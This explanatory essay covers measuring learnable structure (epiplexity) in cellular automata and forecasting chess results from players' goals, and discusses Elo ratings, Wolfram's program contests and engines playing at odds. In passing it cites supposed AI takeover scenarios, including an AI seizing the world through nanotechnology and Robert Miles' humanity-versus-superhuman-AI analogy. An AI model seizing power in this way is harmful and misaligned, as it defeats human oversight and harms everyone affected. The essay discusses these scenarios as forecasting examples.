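Nobody can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate adds up how many fewer bits the network needs to encode each piece of training data after training than when it first processed that piece. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per cell for the first million cells, 0.7 for the next million, and 0.5 after training. The first million cells then contribute 500,000 bits and the next million 200,000, so the estimate is 700,000 bits. Random data give an estimate near zero because the network never improves, and very easy data give a small one because it improves almost at once.

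The figures for the cellular automata come from a more rigorous method, which trains a second network on samples that the first one generates and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Comparisons between rules are therefore more reliable than the absolute bit counts.

The networks were transformers, the type used in language models, with between one and nine layers. Each example gave a network a row of 64 cells and asked for the row 48 steps later, without the rows in between. Before recording a starting row, the researchers ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random one, so that the row already showed the rule's settled behaviour. They measured both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the units of data that a transformer predicts, counting only the final rows. The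 three rules gave very different results:

| Rule | New cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | Did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 has an exact shortcut. Each step moves the pattern one place to the right and swaps black and white, so 48 steps move it 48 places and leave the colours unchanged. Rules 30 and 54 use the same two operations on the same three cells and differ only in the order of the cells, but the networks learned nothing useful about Rule 30 and a great deal about Rule 54. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a network can learn some of their behaviour without getting every cell right.

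An ordinary program can compute the final row of Rule 30, after 48 steps on 64 cells, with 3,072 cell updates. Every network in the experiment does far more arithmetic than that on a single row. Finzi and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty at this size when they describe Rule 30's results as intractable to predict with limited computation. Under their definition, the best program within the networks' time limit would be a short simulator for either Rule 30 or Rule 54, with low epiplexity and no remaining entropy. They list the use of a single type of network as a source of error, but expect such errors to leave most comparisons unchanged. Here the error is large, and the results are better understood as measuring what transformers of this size can learn when they must predict the final row directly.

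Another of their experiments separates missing information from missing computation. They trained three-layer networks to predict the result of only four steps of Rule 30 on a row of 32 cells. The networks learned to do this perfectly when they had the whole starting row. When the researchers hid the first h cells, for h up to 5, the loss settled at h bits, which is the amount of missing information. The training computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the networks were trying all 2ʰ possible starting rows.

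### When simulation comes within reach

If structure matters only because simulation takes too much computation, a predictor that becomes able to simulate should stop needing structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with 64 steps of Rule 54. Some networks again predicted the final row directly. Others, called looped, first predicted intermediate rows, using each one to help predict the next. The researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 stages, with networks of up to 32 layers, and counted the extra rows in both time and bits.

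With 2, 4 or 8 stages, the looped networks did no better than the direct ones. With 16 stages, each prediction covered only four steps. At low compute budgets, the direct networks still gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the 16-stage networks did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. According to Finzi and colleagues, the looped networks had probably learned to apply the rule repeatedly, while the direct ones had been learning about moving patterns and their collisions.

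The experiment fits the invented example well, where a short simulator replaces the long catalogue of shapes. But the explanation rests on the measured description lengths. Finzi and colleagues do not report examining the networks' internal workings to see whether the networks represented particular shapes or carried out the rule. They also regard the sudden drop as unusual. A simple simulator of the weather or of human writing, if one exists, would need so much computation that no realistic increase in computing power would make it usable. For data like these, they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

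Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence. Their definition compares two predictors, one with much more computing time than the other. A system is "epiplexity-emergent" if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the predictor with less time needs more and more extra structure to predict many steps as the system grows. In the Game of Life, both can apply the rule once. Over many steps, the predictor with more time can keep applying it, while the other has to learn about blocks, gliders and their collisions, and a larger grid has room for more kinds of object. Emergence in this sense depends on the predictor's computing time, whereas Bedau's weak emergence depends only on whether a feature can be derived without simulation. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition.

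The amount of structure that can be proved to exist is also very small. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some sources of n-bit data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which is only about 20 for a million bits. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from trained networks.

Chess is the largest example that Finzi and colleagues give. The rules take a few hundred bytes to state, and a short program could play perfectly by trying every continuation to the end, but this would take an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, starts with little more than the rules and learns by playing against itself. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that the computation created the information in that network. The number of parameters is only a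 rough guide to the amount of information, because storing a network's parameters can take far more bits than the network has learned from its data.

### When the learner is at fault

A network's failure to predict a system may not mean that the system is irreducible, partly because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence in a single prediction. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), networks needed at least 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers to predict elementary automata 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps ahead. These numbers are not universal, since Finzi and colleagues' three-layer networks predicted Rule 30 four steps ahead. But the need for more layers at each added step may explain why a network could fail at 48 steps of a rule that is easy to simulate.

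Neural networks can fail to learn even a single step of the Game of Life. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon found that the smallest network capable of representing one step learned it in only 3 of 64 attempts. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the function that each unit applies to its input with an adjustable quadratic one, and their network succeeded in all 128 attempts. The original function changes in only one direction as its input grows, which suits the Game of Life badly because a living cell dies if it has too few or too many neighbours.

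The format of a network's input can matter just as much. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) trained a transformer to continue the Game of Life for eight steps on an 8 × 8 grid whose opposite edges are joined. When the network received the cells' positions as a single list, it got every cell right in 39.1% of tests, and 95% of its errors were at the border. Giving it each cell's row and column instead made it right in every test, with no additional parameters. They also found that accuracy per cell can be misleading, because another network, which had to work out unfamiliar rules from examples, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but completed only 18.9% of its eight-step forecasts without an error.

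Programs that search for formulas also miss some patterns. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ran every three-state, two-symbol Turing machine with a one-sided tape on the inputs 0 to 20. When a machine had not halted within 1,000 steps on some inputs, they used sequence-finding software to predict the missing results from the others. After an improved second attempt, the software still failed on eight machines, not counting duplicates, one of which ran for 894,481,409 steps.

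The outputs of one of the eight begin 21, 43, 1,367, 2,735, 1,398,111, 2,796,223. Zenil and colleagues blame the failure on how fast the numbers grow. But each number in an even place is one more than twice the number before it, and the numbers in odd places have a clear pattern in binary:

```
10101
10101010111
101010101010101011111
```

Each consists of alternating digits followed by a run of 1s, and the runs have lengths 1, 3 and 5. If we count these numbers from k = 0, they equal

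(4ᵃ + 2·4ᵏ)/3 − 1, where a = 2ᵏ⁺¹ + k + 1.

The formula also fits the longer values that Zenil and colleagues print, up to one with 42 digits. That does not prove that the machine follows it for every input, but a failed search for a formula is weak evidence that none exists. Zenil and colleagues also found cases where converting binary outputs to decimal kept the software from detecting a simple pattern.

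Epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor has found, but that structure may not help with a particular question. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained separate language models on five large collections of text. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity tended to have higher average scores on seven unrelated tests, with a correlation of 0.88. But five collections are a small sample, and a higher average does not guarantee a better score on any one test.

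Finzi and colleagues' definition of useful structure applies equally to a catalogue of gliders, a table of stored answers and a description of what a system is trying to achieve. None of their experiments tests whether attributing a goal to a system improves predictions. Under their definition, a goal would count as useful structure only if stating it took fewer bits than it saved in describing the data, such as a list of chess results, and if the predictor could work out what the goal implies within its time limit.

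## Predicting a result from a goal: the chess player and the chess engine

Knowing what a chess player wants can greatly improve a forecast of the result without improving the forecast of any single move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell the two men apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the best move he could find, whichever man was about to play. Since his forecasts for both are the same, it is unclear what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

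He expects the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, treating resignation as a move that leads to a lost position. He can predict very little about the moves, and he cannot say which of the enormous number of winning positions will occur, but a draw or a win for Mr G would count against his prediction. The probability he assigns to a win for Kasparov reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is than Mr G.

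### Whether "intelligent" explains anything

One objection is that "Kasparov will win because he is highly intelligent" only sounds like an explanation. Yudkowsky himself criticized a similar habit in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" doesn't help people predict anything new, and that they could just as well call it magic. In 2012 XiXiDu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, rewrote the essay as *The Futility of Intelligence* to apply the same criticism to forecasts about AI. One of XiXiDu's examples is the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. It is just as informative to say that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology.

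A user called Yvain replied that "intelligent" works like "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or lazy rivals, just as saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out a bigger army, better weapons or luck. Neither word describes the mechanism, but each identifies one of several possible causes.

Luck is the hardest of these to rule out. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary general has a one in sixteen chance of winning four even battles in a row. Suppose that a genius would always win. If half of all generals were geniuses, a general who won all four would have a 94% chance of being one. If only one general in a hundred were a genius, that chance would be 14%, and the chance of a fifth win would be about 57%.

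Calling a chess player intelligent after a game is empty if it means only that the player won. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is intelligent is different because he holds it before the game and could lose a bet on it. But it only lets him forecast that Kasparov will win, and he still can't explain how.

### The drive to the airport

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. Twenty such junctions allow about 3.5 billion sequences of turns. Even if he guessed each turn correctly 90% of the time, he would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. His prediction that they will reach the airport could still be right 99% of the time.

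An ordinary formula can give the result at every step, whereas the airport forecast gives only the end of the journey. Yudkowsky describes a coin that starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute. It will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even, and the same reasoning gives its face after any other number of minutes. The formula for Rule 90 also works for every step. The airport forecast does not even require the starting point, since Yudkowsky would have been just as confident if his friend had lived on the other side of the city and made completely different turns.

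The forecast holds even if the route changes, because the friend chooses each turn for where it leads. If one road is blocked, the friend takes another, so the forecaster does not have to foresee the blockage. A commenter on the essay compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict that the room will stay at about 20°C, even though nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

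### What the forecaster has to assume

Yudkowsky lists what he must believe about his friend: that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. Chess adds an opponent. Written out in full, the inference has four inputs and one output:

| | Chess | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Kasparov wants to win, and has Black | The friend wants to reach the airport |
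| Competence | He finds strong moves in most positions | The friend can plan and knows the city |
| Control | The moves alone decide the game | The car works and some route is open |
| Opposition | Mr G is weaker | Nobody is trying to stop the car |
| Forecast | A final position that is won for Black | Arrival at the airport |

The forecast can fail if any of the inputs is missing. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that someone who doesn't know which colour Kasparov is playing cannot say whether White or Black will win, which is not the same as expecting a draw. A friend who moved to the city yesterday may get lost. At a roulette table, Kasparov would have a goal and his intelligence but no influence over the wheel. Mr G also wants to win and could beat almost anyone else, but Kasparov is the stronger player.

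A forecaster who is 95% sure of each of the four inputs, and treats them as independent, can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. The inputs also go out of date. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue.

A goal can also be more than a single target. Yudkowsky describes it as a preference ordering, which ranks the possible results and allows ties. The friend would rather arrive on time than late, and late than not at all. If an accident closes every road for an hour, the forecaster should expect the friend to arrive late. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects a more intelligent player to lose less badly to an overwhelming enemy than a less intelligent one.

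### Steering and settling

A ball released inside a bowl also ends up in a predictable place, wherever it starts and however complicated its path. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised this objection using a pinball machine. The ball's bounces are very hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will finish in the hole at the bottom, and nobody concludes that gravity is intelligent.

Yudkowsky's own measure of steering also applies to the ball. In *Optimization* (2008), he measures a system's optimization by the fraction of its possible end states that rank at least as high in its preferences as the one it reached. If the fraction is one in a million, the system has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If we divide the inside of the bowl into a million equal patches and treat the ball as preferring lower ones, it scores about 20 bits by coming to rest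 in the lowest patch.

The measure does exclude some other cases, such as the air in a room "trying" to spread out. The air scores almost zero because nearly every possible arrangement of its molecules is spread out. Predicting that it will spread out is very safe because the prediction rules out so little.

The ball and the driver respond differently to obstacles because the ball moves according to the forces acting on it at each moment, while the driver chooses turns by where they will lead. If the bowl has a small dip halfway up its side, a slow ball may stay there, even though a slight push over the dip's rim would let it roll much lower. A driver who finds the road blocked will turn round and drive away from the airport for a while to reach it by another road. Another reader made the same point about water, which does not flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later.

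A goal is also unnecessary for predicting where the ball will stop, because a forecast from physics takes just as little computation. Friction gradually takes away the ball's energy until it can no longer climb out of whatever dip it is in, whether that is the bottom of the bowl or the dip in the side. Someone who reasons only from a goal of being as low as possible will fail to predict that the ball can stop in the side dip.

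The thermostat is an intermediate case. It compensates for a cold night or a crowd of guests, but if someone leaves a window open in winter and the heating cannot keep up, it will not close the window. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *Aiming at the Target*, argued that steering means continually correcting one's course, which does not require a plan. He had built a simulated robot that walked over uneven ground and hunted for food without planning, remembering or predicting anything. To show how little a plan achieves on its own, he suggested giving someone a list of turns without telling them the destination, and seeing where they end up. Nick Tarleton objected that this person does not have the goal, since a closed street would defeat them. Kennaway answered that a closed street would also defeat someone who had the goal but stuck to the plan.

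For a forecaster, whether a system plans matters less than whether it changes its actions when circumstances change, and how many kinds of obstacle it can overcome. Steering is therefore a matter of degree. The driver can deal with many more disturbances than the thermostat can, so a forecast based on the driver's goal holds in many more situations.

Another difficulty is that an observer can invent a goal for anything after the event. In response to *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that, without some limit on the possible preferences, one could explain any behaviour as an attempt to satisfy some preference. For example, one could attribute to a stone in a field a preference for being exactly where it is. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, suspected that a high optimization score may show only that the observer chose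 a target to fit the process.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the preferences must make some results more surprising than others before they happen. If the stone could have been in any of a million places, stating which place it "wanted" takes about 20 bits, the same as stating where it is, so the goal saves no bits. A goal is worth stating if it helps with many forecasts. For example, the friend still wants to reach the airport after a wrong turn, and will probably want to on the next visit too.

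### What a rating lead is worth

Chess players can put a number on competence. The Elo system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Some other values are:

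| Lead d | Expected score E |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A win scores 1 and a draw ½, so the expected score E is not the probability of winning. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

Forecasting the result from the players' ratings takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas Stockfish examines several million positions a second. At five million a second, it would examine 12 billion positions over forty moves of a minute each. Finding the engine's moves by simulation would mean repeating all that work and simulating its opponent too. The comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the games played to produce the ratings, but the same ratings can be used for any number of forecasts.

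We can measure the value of the forecast in bits, using log₂(1/p) as in the minimum description length principle. If a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely, the result takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A result that the forecaster gave a probability of 0.99 takes only 0.0145 bits. (This is the probability of a single result, not an expected score.) If the forecaster splits the remaining 1% equally between the other two results, either of them takes about 7.6 bits. If these probabilities are accurate, the forecaster needs about 0.09 bits per game on average, about 1.49 fewer than with equal probabilities.

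In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky applies a closely related test to goals: a goal must save more bits than it takes to state. If stating the players' goals and relative strength took 100 bits, the statement would save that many after about 67 games. The statement would also meet the time limit that Finzi and colleagues added to such tests, because even a predictor with very little computing power could use it.

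Predicting the result of a chess game leaves most of the moves unpredicted. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an opponent with 37 legal moves. If all 37 are equally likely, it takes about 5.2 bits to record which one the opponent makes, or 208 bits for forty such moves. An opponent who wants to win is unlikely to make obvious blunders, so knowing the opponent's goal saves some of these bits. But a perfect forecast of the result (win, loss or draw) saves at most 1.58 bits.

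### Whether chess skill lies on one scale

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is partly about whether it makes sense to give each chess player a single number, as the Elo formula does. Mr Humman, a small-town club player, thinks he has a 40% chance of beating Mr Assi, a visiting International Master. A young woman, Tessa, tells him that someone with Assi's title has a rating of at least 2400, so Humman would need about 2330. Under the Elo formula, a 70-point lead does give an expected score of 0.60. Humman objects that no single number can sum up a player, because some people are better at forks (attacking two pieces at once) and others at pawn positions or a favourite opening. He therefore thinks that nobody in the "top tier", where he places himself, is simply better than anyone else there. He then loses to Assi, who is playing two other people at the same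 time and editing an essay between moves.

Tessa claims that results are mostly transitive, not that players have a number in their heads. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. The formula gives exact expected scores. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 points above C, then A should score 0.76 against B, B should score 0.76 against C, and A should score 0.91 against C. The rules of a game do not guarantee transitivity. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, but loses to one who always chooses paper. The scissors player beats the paper player, so no set of ratings could represent these results.

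To explain how one scale can coexist with many separate skills, Tessa imagines comparing two players in every position their games are likely to reach. In each position, an arrow points towards the player whose move would probably be better. If 90% of the arrows point to the same player, that player will usually win, even if the other player understands some positions better.

A reply from November 2025, apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, accepts that ratings mostly work but criticises the arrows, because they depend on one move being better than another regardless of the opponent. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, but a move that loses against a perfect opponent can be the best practical choice against a human who will never find the right answer. Elite players may prepare an opening that an engine rates 0.3 of a pawn worse because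 they expect their opponent not to have studied it. The arrows also count positions that a player would never choose to enter. A rival's weakness in playing Humman's favourite opening matters little as long as the rival plays well against it.

The dependence on the opponent is greatest for a fully specified engine. As apriiori notes, if an engine always makes the same move in the same position, someone could in principle memorise a sequence of moves that beats it, unless the engine is good enough to draw against perfect play. A beginner who had learned such a sequence would win despite a very low rating, and the formula would have given a high probability to the wrong result.

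None of this helps Humman, who has no such sequence. An approximate scale can still separate players whose ratings are hundreds of points apart. It is least reliable at ranking players with similar ratings, but the forecast for them is a close contest anyway.

### Forecasting a stronger player

Kasparov plays chess better than almost anyone who makes forecasts about him. Yudkowsky discusses this situation in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing about characters more intelligent than himself. When he submitted one such story, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

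Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than the machine, so they could not foresee its moves, although they knew it would try to win. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI. But the Deep Blue argument does not rule out predicting the program by simulation, since someone with enough time to carry out its search could also play just as well. It rules out only a forecaster who can predict every move during a normal game but is still the weaker player.

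An agent can be hard to predict without being strong. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* suggested that Kasparov would find a weak player's moves harder to predict than the weak player would find Kasparov's. Kasparov would know that his opponent would eventually leave a piece undefended, but not when. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among options they find difficult to consider.

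*Expected Creative Surprises* uses a random player to separate uncertainty about moves from uncertainty about the result. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move in every position, and a computer chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for each of the computer's moves is the same as if Kasparov were playing, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and to lose badly to Kasparov. He is pleased when the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, because it is probably a blunder, but when Kasparov makes one, he assumes Kasparov has seen something he missed.

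The same probabilities can support opposite forecasts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every position has one natural move and ten odd ones. In nine positions out of ten, all the odd moves are terrible. In the tenth, one of them is brilliant, but Yudkowsky cannot tell which positions have a brilliant move or which move it is. Kasparov plays the brilliant move if there is one and the natural move otherwise. Yudkowsky therefore gives the natural move a probability of 90% and each odd move 1%. The computer chooses its moves at random with those probabilities, so over forty moves each player makes about four odd ones. All of Kasparov's odd moves are brilliant, but on average only one in a hundred of the computer's is.

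Yudkowsky's forecast of the result therefore depends on knowing that Kasparov chooses moves because they help him win, which his move probabilities leave out. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* used this to distinguish Kasparov from a simplified pinball machine in which the ball goes left or right at random at each junction. Those probabilities are enough to calculate where the ball is likely to finish, since the ball has no goal to consider. The difference depends on the forecaster's limited computing power. With unlimited computing time, Yudkowsky could identify the brilliant moves himself and would then forecast different moves for Kasparov and the computer.

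In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski considers what a weaker forecaster needs to know about a stronger agent's beliefs. If Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more, he needs to know her goal but has little use for a separate list of her beliefs. He is not aware of any mistakes she makes, so his own beliefs are his best guide to hers. He can also learn from her actions. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. Similarly, a weak player who sees Kasparov give up his queen can infer that the sacrifice probably works, without understanding why.

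Greater skill is no longer an advantage when a game is simple enough for the weaker player to master. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the game. The same applies to draughts, a much larger game. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, so anyone able to look up the right replies could draw against an opponent who wants to win, however intelligent that opponent is.

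## When knowing the goals does not reveal the result

Suppose Stockfish plays a copy of itself on the same computer. Both copies aim to win, and at most one can, so knowing their goals doesn't help predict which one will. Their equal ratings don't help either, because an expected score of 0.5 each fits a hundred draws as well as fifty wins for each side.

Past games are more useful here. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a post on a computer chess forum, Jouni reports games between Stockfish engines without a library of prepared openings. When each side had a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98% of the games were drawn. With twice as much time, all of them were. If White and Black each win half of the other 2%, a forecaster who knows these frequencies needs an average of only about 0.16 bits to record each result, compared with 1.58 if all three results were equally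 likely. The results are very predictable, and the most likely one is a draw, in which neither engine achieves its goal.

### What perfect play would settle

The minimax value of a position is the result that follows if neither player makes a mistake. To find it, we work backwards from the end of the game. We score a final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. When it is White's turn, a position is worth the highest score that White can move to, and when it is Black's turn, the lowest. Suppose that White has two possible moves. The first lets Black choose between +1 and −1, and the second lets Black choose between 0 and +1. The position is worth

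max(min(+1, −1), min(0, +1)) = max(−1, 0) = 0.

A player who follows a perfect strategy gets at least this value, whatever the opponent does. But the value determines the result only if both players play perfectly. If Black blunders, White can win from a position that was worth only a draw.

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the value of the starting position but may not provide a strategy. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves that value from the start, and a strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise. Their proof that draughts is a draw is a weak solution. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they needed to search only about 10¹⁴ of them. The strategy never loses, but the proof does not always show how to beat an opponent who makes a losing mistake.

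Chess has about 10²⁴ times as many positions as draughts, and nobody has solved it at any of the three levels. A reply to Jouni argues that the engines' draws are overwhelming evidence, though not proof, that chess is a draw. Endgame tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, and Lichess' *Op1* announced another 63 tebibytes of results for a large subset of practical eight-piece positions.

Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reports Musk's prediction that chess "will be fully solved one day" and his remark that very few moves are not stupid. Ruling out stupid moves helps only with White's side of a proof that White can force a win. The proof needs just one good move for White in each position, but it also needs an answer to every legal move by Black, even the stupid ones.

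In 1956 Martin Kruskal, a strong player from Princeton, played the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos in the first game of chess skill between a person and a computer. They used a 6 × 6 board without bishops, and Kruskal, playing White without a queen, won in 38 moves. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* proves that after Kruskal's first move, Black could have forced a win in 21. The proof covers 267,410,115 positions and took several centuries of processor time, whereas MANIAC I searched two moves ahead. The minimax value was therefore a win for the computer, and anyone who had relied on it to predict the result would have been wrong.

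### Wolfram's contests between small programs

Chess engines are strong because people have spent decades improving them. In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram studied programs that no one had selected for skill. He listed every program of certain small sizes and made them play one another.

Most of the contests used a game called matching pennies. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The first player gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the reverse holds for the second player. Each program chooses its next move based on its opponent's earlier moves, and none uses chance.

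The simplest programs were finite state machines. Such a machine has a few states, each labelled with a move. It plays the move for its current state, and its opponent's move then determines its next state. For example, a two-state machine can start with 0 and then copy its opponent's last move. As the first player, it always matches an opponent that plays only 0, but it never matches one that alternates between 0 and 1 after the first round, because it is always one move behind. A machine that starts with 0 and then plays the opposite of its opponent's last move has the reverse results, so neither machine is stronger in general.

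There are 22 distinct two-state machines and 956 distinct three-state ones. Wolfram calculated each machine's average payoff per round, first against each opponent and then over all of them:

| Machine | Opponents | Average payoff | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | All 22 two-state machines | 0.151 | 58% |
| Best three-state machine | All 22 two-state machines | 0.593 | 80% |
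| A ten-state machine | All 22 two-state machines | 1 | 100% in the long run |
| The same ten-state machine | All 956 three-state machines | 0.603 | 80% |

The three-state machine does well because it ends up behaving the same way as many of the two-state machines. Wolfram found the ten-state machine by making random changes to a machine and keeping each change unless it lowered the average payoff against the 22. Different opponents send it into different groups of its states, so it has a separate way of beating each one.

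He also scored the machines on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The best two-state machine cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for ever. Its average payoff is about −0.866, and it takes the lead only after 13 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent, ranks quite low, though it won Robert Axelrod's famous tournament of programs that people had submitted. How well a strategy does therefore depends on which other strategies are playing.

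Another set of programs used cellular automata. The opponent's moves so far form the starting row, the automaton runs for as many steps as there have been moves, and the last cell gives the program's next move. Wolfram tried 16 simple rules, in which each new cell depends on only two others. Rules 6 and 7 of this family (not the elementary rules with those numbers) behave simply on their own. When they play matching pennies against each other, their moves look unpredictable and show no sign of repeating, and after 500 rounds it is still unclear which will win.

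Wolfram concludes that to find out how such contests turn out, there is "basically no choice but to run them and see what happens". He makes an exception for programs that win systematically, which he thinks they typically do by exploiting a "pocket of computational reducibility", some regularity that works against every opponent of a certain type.

The conclusion is too strong for the finite state machines. A pair of two-state machines has only four combinations of states, so it must repeat one by the fifth round. From then on the machines repeat the same cycle of moves, as Wolfram points out. After simulating a few rounds, anyone can calculate the score after a million. Rules 6 and 7 are a better example of a contest that may have no shortcut, although nobody has proved that it has none.

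The study also doesn't show that forecasts based on goals fail for players that pursue goals. A finite state machine's moves do not depend on the payoffs. The same two machines make the same moves whether Wolfram scores them on matching pennies or on the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike Stockfish, which chooses moves for their predicted results, these machines do not compare possible moves or look ahead, so there is no reason to expect that knowing the payoffs will reveal who wins.

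The ten-state machine doesn't look ahead either, but Wolfram selected it for high payoffs against 22 opponents, and its results are much easier to forecast. It beats all 22. It also does well against the 956 three-state machines, though it doesn't win every contest.

Even much stronger players would still have trouble against opponents of equal strength. In matching pennies, any program that does not use chance will lose to an opponent that can simulate it in time to choose the winning reply. The program D used this trick against its predictor. Tossing a fair coin in every round guarantees an average payoff of 0, and no strategy can guarantee more. If two equally powerful players try to predict each other, they cannot both succeed, because one wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

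### A strong engine with missing pieces

Even a much stronger player may lose if it has too little to work with. Chess players call it giving odds when the stronger side starts without certain pieces. The engine's goal stays the same, and so does its program. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an amateur's games at odds against Stockfish 14. The amateur's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, so in a normal game the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of less than one in a million. With pieces missing from Stockfish's side, the results were very different:

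| Missing pieces | Amateur's results |
|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | Won about 2% of games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Queen | Won nine games out of ten |

A queen is usually counted as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Stockfish started without its queen, so it had 30 points and the amateur had 39, which is 30% more. The amateur played safely and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would raise the amateur's advantage to 50%, with 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps. The missing rook mattered much less than the two missing bishops, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

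The essay uses these games to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster, and argued that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. The essay's reply is that his argument also implies Stockfish would win without its queen. But the games don't show how large an advantage people would need outside chess, where the essay accepts that secret information and new technology would favour the more intelligent side.

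Stockfish was also a poor choice for this experiment. It searches for moves that are good against strong replies, but when it is missing a queen, every move loses to strong replies. Its best practical chance is a move that a human is likely to answer badly. Some commenters on the essay suspected that an engine designed to exploit human mistakes would do much better, and the developers of Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, soon built one.

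The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these odds-playing versions of Leela on his home computers. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, describe how they work. In training, a network that starts with missing pieces plays about 100,000 to 500,000 games against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so the first network learns to play at odds with one colour and to predict human moves for the other. During a game, the search assumes that the opponent will keep playing like a human. Mcgowan says that a long search still "refutes itself" by finding the correct answers to its own traps, so it stops setting them.

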